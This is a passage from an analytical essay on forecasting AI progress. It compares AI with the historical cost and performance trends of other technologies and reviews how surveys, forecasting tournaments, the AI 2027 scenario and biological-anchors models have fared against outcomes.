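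With the short record, most of the error comes from not knowing the true rate. The typical error (the square root of the variance) is about 1.6 times as large as with the long record. The forecaster must also estimate K from the same record. When errors are measured relative to that estimate, the expected squared error doubles for the short record but rises by only 4% for the long one. Real errors were even larger, because unusually good or bad years tended to cluster.

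Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had bigger shocks. Their fitted line allows a rough calculation for AI. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, K would be about 0.86. With five past changes, a forecast for the next decade would be threefold a year, with a typical range from 1.9 to 4.8. That sounds tolerable, but over ten years it is the difference between a 550-fold gain and a six-million-fold one. With 50 past changes, the range would narrow to between 2.2 and 4.0 a year. (None of their technologies improved quite this fast, so the line may not hold for AI.)

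Their results apply to technologies that improved. They started with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because the data didn't show a significant fall in cost. That makes sense for a study of how improvement continues, but it leaves out cases that a forecaster at the beginning would have had to consider.

Forecasters have no standard correction for optimism or pessimism. Farmer and Lafond found that, at long horizons, progress was slightly slower than their forecasts. But a comparison described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) found that the costs of six energy technologies fell faster than both experts and statistical models had predicted.

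These studies also measure something different from what AI forecasters want to know. They track the cost of a fixed unit, such as a watt of solar panel capacity. The matching trend in AI is the falling price of a given capability. That price could keep falling even if the best models stopped getting better.

### Five technologies people badly wanted

Solar panels are the most encouraging case. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell 2,330-fold after inflation between 1956 and 2013, from $256 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82. Panels are small and identical, so manufacturers could make enormous numbers of them and improve the process as they went. Germany and other countries guaranteed a good price for solar electricity while it was still expensive, and Chinese factories then greatly expanded production.

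The share of sunlight that solar panels turn into electricity rose only from about 6% in the 1950s to a little over 20%, and physics limits the usual design to about a third. Solar power transformed the energy industry mostly by becoming cheap. AI could transform office work the same way, since copying a finished model costs almost nothing. But solar's long fall in price is weak evidence that the best models will keep getting smarter.

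Genome sequencing improved much faster and less evenly. The US National Human Genome Research Institute puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007 and less than $8,000 by early 2012. Public funders had set a target of $1,000, and several companies raced to build machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. A forecaster who extended the trend from late 2007 to early 2012 would have expected a genome to cost less than a tenth of a cent by 2022, when it actually cost about $500.

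Much of the gain came from switching to the new machines, which laboratories could do only once. Competition had also weakened, because one company, Illumina, had come to sell most of the machines. In 2022 a new rival, Ultima, announced that it could sequence a genome for $100, and Illumina announced a machine that would cut its own cost per genome to about $200. Reasoning training may have given AI a similar one-time gain. But several strong AI developers now compete at the frontier, and developers have already changed methods more than once.

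Commercial nuclear power began in the same decade as solar, with strong government support, but became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of American nuclear electricity generally doubled or tripled, and that forecasts of it were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Each plant was a huge project that took years, so builders had few chances to apply lessons from one plant to the next. Regulators and engineers also changed designs during construction, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

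As with nuclear power, the public fears a rare disaster from AI, and one serious accident could lead to rules that greatly slow development. AI data centres are also becoming as large and hard to build as power stations. But AI developers release new models every few months and learn from each one, which reactor builders could never do.

Airliners stopped getting faster even though engineers could build faster ones. The DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900. At the same rate of growth, airliners would have reached 2,700 by 1980, but today's fly at about 900. Concorde flew at more than 2,000 from 1976 to 2003, but it used far more fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only two airlines bought it. Manufacturers worked on reducing fuel use instead, and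 flying became much cheaper.

Customers could lose interest in smarter AI in the same way, if cheap models do nearly everything they need. There are two reasons to doubt the comparison. A faster plane saves a few hours on the same trip, while a more capable model can do work that earlier ones couldn't. Engineers also knew in advance that drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, whereas nobody has identified a similar barrier for AI.

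Self-driving cars are the closest comparison, since they use many of the same methods. In a 2004 contest for driverless vehicles, the best entrant covered about 12 kilometres of a desert route more than 200 kilometres long. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar route. Google started its own project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin suggested that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, but in only a few cities. Uber and Ford had given up on their efforts by then.

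Rare situations delayed self-driving cars. American roads see roughly one death for every 130 million kilometres of driving, so a car that makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 kilometres is technically impressive but far too dangerous to sell. AI agents have a similar problem wherever mistakes do serious harm, and a model's time horizon at 50% reliability is weak evidence of whether it could manage a company's accounts unsupervised. An agent writing software, however, can run tests and try again. Self-driving cars did eventually arrive, so their history is better evidence for long delays than for a ceiling.

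These five cases would make a poor base rate because they were chosen to show different outcomes, and a solar enthusiast or a nuclear engineer would have chosen five others.

### Which cases count?

The economist Robin Hanson has long urged people to take the outside view of AI, and he uses a very broad reference class. He treats farming and industry as precedents because each was a new way of living that made the whole economy grow faster. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and has doubled about every 15 years under industry. Another 60-fold jump in speed would mean a doubling every three months. Yet Hanson also used the history of innovation to argue, against Yudkowsky in 2008, that gains from AI would probably spread across many organisations instead of letting one project get far ahead of the rest of the world.

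The outside view doesn't automatically favour caution. A forecaster who compares AI with the Industrial Revolution rather than with earlier software will expect a transformation rather than steady improvement. We can't tell from history which comparison is right, because that depends on what AI is and how it works, which are the details the outside view is supposed to leave out.

In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends the method for personal plans and some small organisations, where people have done much the same thing many times before. He doesn't think it works for machines smarter than people, because nothing in the historical record is similar enough. He requires a reference class to be a large sample of closely matched cases, and he calls anything looser an analogy. Hanson's argument is an analogy by that standard, because it rests on a sample of two.

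In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, recalled hearing someone say that because nobody had ever seen AGI take off, any attempt to understand it must rely on the outside view. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work best if there had been many take-offs to learn from.

Kokotajlo also listed what people meant by the term. Besides using reference classes, they meant extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea sounded too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence from tournaments supports reference classes, so people who used the same name for a hunch made it seem better supported than it was. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead.

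One reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and nobody gives up those words. Another still found it useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns, such as a trend, from arguments about mechanisms, such as how a model learns. That is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but Kokotajlo's practical advice holds up well, because a listener learns almost nothing from "On the outside view, this is unlikely" until the speaker lists the cases.

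### Where to use it

The outside view works well for many of the smaller questions inside an AI forecast. If a company says a new data centre will open in 18 months, a forecaster can look up how late comparable construction projects ran. Planners already do this. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association recommended using reference classes in addition to engineers' own estimates.

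The history of other technologies can supply a starting point for the large questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a system for training AI models to forecast, includes an instruction to find the typical outcome for similar cases and then adjust for the specifics. Davidson meant his 8% to be used as this kind of starting point. To adjust it, a forecaster uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of an event by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't.

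Suppose a forecaster starts from Davidson's figures for AGI by 2036 and then takes account of AI's recent record, including proofs of famous theorems and software tasks that take people a week. The table shows the result if that record is three or 20 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036. (Both factors are invented, and the table ignores the small correction for the years since 2021.)

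| Starting chance | Record 3 times as likely | Record 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 8% | 21% | 63% |
| 18% | 40% | 81% |

The starting point still matters a lot, so two people can agree on how strong the recent evidence is and still reach very different forecasts. But the factor matters just as much, and a forecaster can't get it from any set of past technologies. It has to come from an inside view of how models learn, what they still can't do, and how much more compute and research would help.

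## How past forecasts turned out and why researchers still disagree

An inside view depends on someone's judgment, so it helps to know how accurate past judgments have been. Most of the recent forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Some groups were off by much more than others, and a few well-known predictions overestimated the pace.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who went on to lead the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 published AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander later compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023. He found that the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. They correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

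Grace asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022. This time nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached another five milestones three months after the survey closed, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

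Alexander suspects that many people choose a length of time that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Researchers with firm views about dates would have given roughly the same ones in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, while researchers who always said "about five years from now" would have given dates six years later in the second survey. The typical date moved three years later, halfway between the two. Guesses like these did well in 2016 because the easier milestones were several years away, and badly in 2022 because AI was about to reach them.

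Forecasts of human-level AI drifted similarly. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers who had also taken part in 2016 moved their combined forecast for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened the expected wait by 11 years.

Researchers did even worse on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd thinks AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, with its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

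### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results of the first 38 questions to resolve.

The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the AI results that occurred. The first three rows cover benchmarks of competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and understanding of long passages.

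| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability. Language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four outcomes, so they are not independent tests. It would be safer to treat them as one test that favours the experts' view of AI by perhaps 3 to 1 than to multiply the four ratios, which would give about 65 to 1.

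The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Experts did worse than superforecasters on this topic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

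Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This result is not as bad as it sounds, because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

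The institute found almost no correlation between how well people forecast 2024 and how worried they were about 2100. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict AI's progress during 2025. It recruited them mostly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the actual results.

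| | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, while the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high and the one for Cybench was much too low. Based on the forecasters' written explanations, Epoch AI guesses that they underestimated Cybench scores partly because they didn't extend the existing trend. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, since these would suggest that a model could help with attacks.

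The respondents' forecasts of revenue and public opinion were less accurate than their benchmark forecasts. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

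Todd's October 2026 review covered the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone he scored had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. For example, most forecasters on an expert panel expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours. He attributes his own misses partly to being unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He had often chosen a number halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

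Company leaders were the main exception, as their forecasts tended to be slightly too early. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists several such misses. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Much earlier, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site grades four of its five settled forecasts as misses, but it deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and people who want attention have reason to name early dates.

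Forecasters of every kind also tend to be too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025), a computer scientist, asked his readers 30 questions about AI and had them answer each with a range they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question, about programming contests, so many ranges were narrow and far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found similar overconfidence on the other questions, both among people who expected AI to replace everyone's job and those who thought it was a fad.

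### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

AI progress was at first slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

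The forecasters had trouble grading their time horizon forecast because the graph they originally published contained a mistake. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace on a corrected version, so whether the forecast looks bad or good depends on which graph you use.

The AI 2027 scenario has looked more accurate since then. In August the group estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, five months earlier than in the scenario.

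The authors' own forecasts changed a lot over the same period. The table shows their median dates for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to fire its human software engineers to do so.

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By November they and their co-authors expected a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027.

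New data caused some of these changes. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain that METR's revised test and several new models led them to expect faster growth in the time horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change is much closer to a hunch, though it may be a good one. With a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement moves the Automated Coder's forecast arrival about six months earlier.

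In August the group came to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version subtracts one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes the result doubles at a steady rate. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. But Anthropic's staff had estimated a speed-up of 4. Starting from 3 takes only 2.7 doublings, which moves the date to September 2027.

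By then the group had three methods, which gave similar dates. The group called this a "somewhat encouraging sign" that the forecast was robust. The agreement was weak evidence of that, because the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. Three months later the group revised the forecast again, after METR's report implied a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

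Forecasters should revise their forecasts as new evidence arrives. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance must eventually move to 0% or 100%. But they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their revisions. If Kokotajlo had known in January that he would choose an earlier date in August, he should have chosen it in January. His date moved earlier three times in a row in 2026, which would happen one time in eight if each move were equally likely to go either way. In 2025, the group had moved its dates later by several years, so the direction of the moves is only weak evidence of bias.

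The size of the changes is more worrying, at least for Lifland. In August he gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027, and his range extended to 2070. He now thinks an even more capable AI will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's new view is much closer to the middle of his August range. A change as large as Lifland's should be rare if his August range captured the uncertainty well, which is a reason to treat the new dates as less certain than a model's output makes them look.

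The latest revision could also be a mistake. It relies heavily on one report about one company, and METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3. If reinforcement learning caused more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks, the August model was less wrong than its authors now believe. They looked for the error in the model but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

### What went wrong with biological anchors

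Ajeya Cotra published the most influential earlier model in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. She started from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, and used several comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much it might take to train an AI that could transform the economy. One anchor was the computing a brain does while a child grows up, and another was all the computing animals' brains did over evolution. She then estimated how fast better methods would reduce the amount needed, and when somebody could afford the reduced amount. Her median date for such an AI was about 2050.

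Alexander and his readers reviewed this forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and he thinks nearly everything in it was about right except its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The table shows how much difference this assumption makes over six years.

| Compute needed halves every | Reduction from 2020 to 2026 |
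|---|---|
| 30 months (the middle of Cotra's assumption) | 5-fold |
| 16 months (a 2020 study of image recognition) | 23-fold |
| 8 months (Epoch AI's later estimate for language models) | 512-fold |

By Epoch AI's estimate, training a given model in 2026 takes about a hundredth of the compute that Cotra's assumption implies. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples every year, a factor of 100 equals more than three years of growth. The gap between the estimate and the assumption keeps growing.

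Alexander defends Cotra's choice by saying that the image-recognition study was the only one available. Even if Cotra had used its figure without any caution, her forecast would still have been too late. One commenter suggests, less charitably, that social pressure had more or less fixed the conclusion beforehand, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. As evidence, the commenter points out that Cotra later shortened her forecast by changing about five other things, so she had plenty of freedom to get a different answer.

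The commenter's claim is hard to test, and it doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. But what it describes is possible in a model with many uncertain inputs. The same model has produced dates about 50 years apart. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) used some of the tournament superforecasters' answers as inputs and got a median date of about 2080. Cotra's own median at the time was 2040, and Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis with updated trends that gives a date around 2030.

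Cotra's later record is excellent, incidentally. She came third of the 421 people in the survey about 2025.

### Two wordings, two dates

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would reach human level (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions date from 2016.

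| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. The date forecast for all jobs should be no later than the date for all tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines. Respondents may have understood the question that way, but it asked only whether such machines could be built. In 2016 the question came after others about particular occupations, so respondents may have had surgeons and lawyers in mind. Either way, many of them probably had no settled view before they were asked.

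Superforecasters were inconsistent too. According to Hadshar, they gave a median probability of 3.8% that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2070, but only 3% that it would by 2100. About 26% thought artificial general intelligence was at least 50% likely by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which is almost the same period.

Even turning survey answers into a published date takes judgment. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives only three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. An analyst has to draw a curve through each person's points, then combine the curves. Suppose five researchers give human-level AI a 5%, 10%, 20%, 70% and 95% chance by 2040. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%, so a newspaper could honestly report either.

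### How one trend gives different dates

Forecasters can agree on everything that has happened so far and still predict dates years apart. Suppose two agree that the best model in May 2026 had a time horizon of 16 hours. One thinks AI could replace a human researcher once its horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The other thinks the horizon must reach 6,000 hours, or three years of work. The first threshold is 7.0 doublings away (16 × 2<sup>7</sup> is about 2,000), and the second is 8.6.

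They may also disagree about how long a doubling will take. Someone who trusts the recent trend might say four months, while someone who expects a return to the pace since 2019 might say seven.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| 6,000 hours | 34 months (March 2029) | 60 months (May 2031) |

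The doubling time matters more here than the endpoint. Tripling the required horizon adds six to 11 months, while the slower doubling time adds 21 to 26 months.

The dates in the table also depend on the doubling time staying constant. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, perhaps because AI is helping with research, the earliest date moves from 28 months to 21. If each takes 10% longer, perhaps because chips or ideas are running short, the latest moves from 60 months to 88. The forecasts then range from early 2028 to late 2033, without any disagreement about the measurements.

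Forecasters who agree about the whole path of benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much longer timelines. They disagree less about how quickly scores will rise than about whether high scores mean AI is close to doing real jobs, which better benchmark data can't settle. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

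Forecasters also differ in how strongly they expect the future to resemble the past. In the tournament, teams with short timelines pointed to impressive recent progress, and others replied that this gave too much weight to a few recent years. Superforecasters' habit of expecting little change works well on most subjects, as the success of the no-change rule shows, but it worked badly on AI. To abandon the habit, they would have to decide that AI is an exception, a claim people have made about many technologies that turned out to be ordinary.

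Some of this disagreement may depend on events that haven't happened yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. Forecasters raised their estimates to 18% when assuming that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. So at least part of the gap seems to be about whether AI will become that good at research, and the next few years should provide evidence.

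### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who choose to forecast AI are unusual. Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, while the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a median forecast of 2047. Most of the Digest's respondents with experience in AI had five years or less, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The surveys of researchers also have a selection problem, since only 17% of those Grace contacted in 2022 replied.

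The choice of forecasters can make a large difference even to short-term forecasts. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most of his fellow panellists. Months earlier, the Digest's median respondent had predicted 40% by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. The Digest's respondents, who spent their days thinking about AI, did much better on this question than the panel, which had a wider range of members. But they overestimated how much the public would care about AI, and the panel's forecasts would have looked better if progress had been slow for several years.

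The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, started in 2025, is a newer source of expert opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Asking the same people repeatedly makes it easier to see who changes their mind and when. The institute returned to one of its original questions, about AI's effect on society by 2040, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

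The panel's members disagreed widely, which the median forecasts don't show. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025, a quarter of its experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. The median superforecaster predicted slow progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. But *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that a quarter of superforecasters expected scores of at least 60% on its hardest problems by 2030. Reporting only the median would have left out the people who were closest to being right.

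Some forecasters have incentives to predict early dates, and others to predict late ones. A company leader who predicts powerful AI soon may find it easier to raise money, and Sarma and colleagues warn that large investments and bold forecasts can reinforce each other without either being independent evidence. Safety campaigners also have a reason to favor early dates, because a distant danger rarely persuades a government to act. Academics have a reason to favor later dates, because a three-year forecast risks making them look foolish and a 30-year forecast probably won't be checked until after they retire.

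A forecaster's incentives are a reason to look closely at a forecast, but poor evidence that it is wrong. Company leaders have had strong reasons to exaggerate, yet by Todd's account they still came closer than superforecasters, who had much less to gain. Another commenter in the discussion of biological anchors says they have repeatedly gone wrong by adjusting for people's motives, and recommends looking at people's arguments and track records instead.

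### Does discussion bring forecasters together?

The 2022 tournament partly tested this. Forecasters worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. At the end, superforecasters had a median date of 2060, and AI experts 2046, for a system that could, among other things, pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person. Hadshar reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

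During the tournament, the spread of forecast dates fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among AI experts. The superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the experts' roughly tripled on the question of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that artificial general intelligence exists. Only five to nine AI experts answered these questions, so one person changing their mind could have greatly changed the experts' spread.

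The superforecasters may not have learned much about AI from each other, either. The organisers couldn't wait until 2060 to award prizes, so they scored long-term questions by how well people predicted other forecasters' answers. This gave everyone a reason to move towards the group's view, whether or not its arguments were good.

The institute later tried a smaller, more intensive version, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. By then the two groups understood each other's arguments, so misunderstanding can't have been the main cause of the disagreement.

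Events may do more than discussion to narrow the disagreement. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including the one on whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and AI experts gave it 9%.
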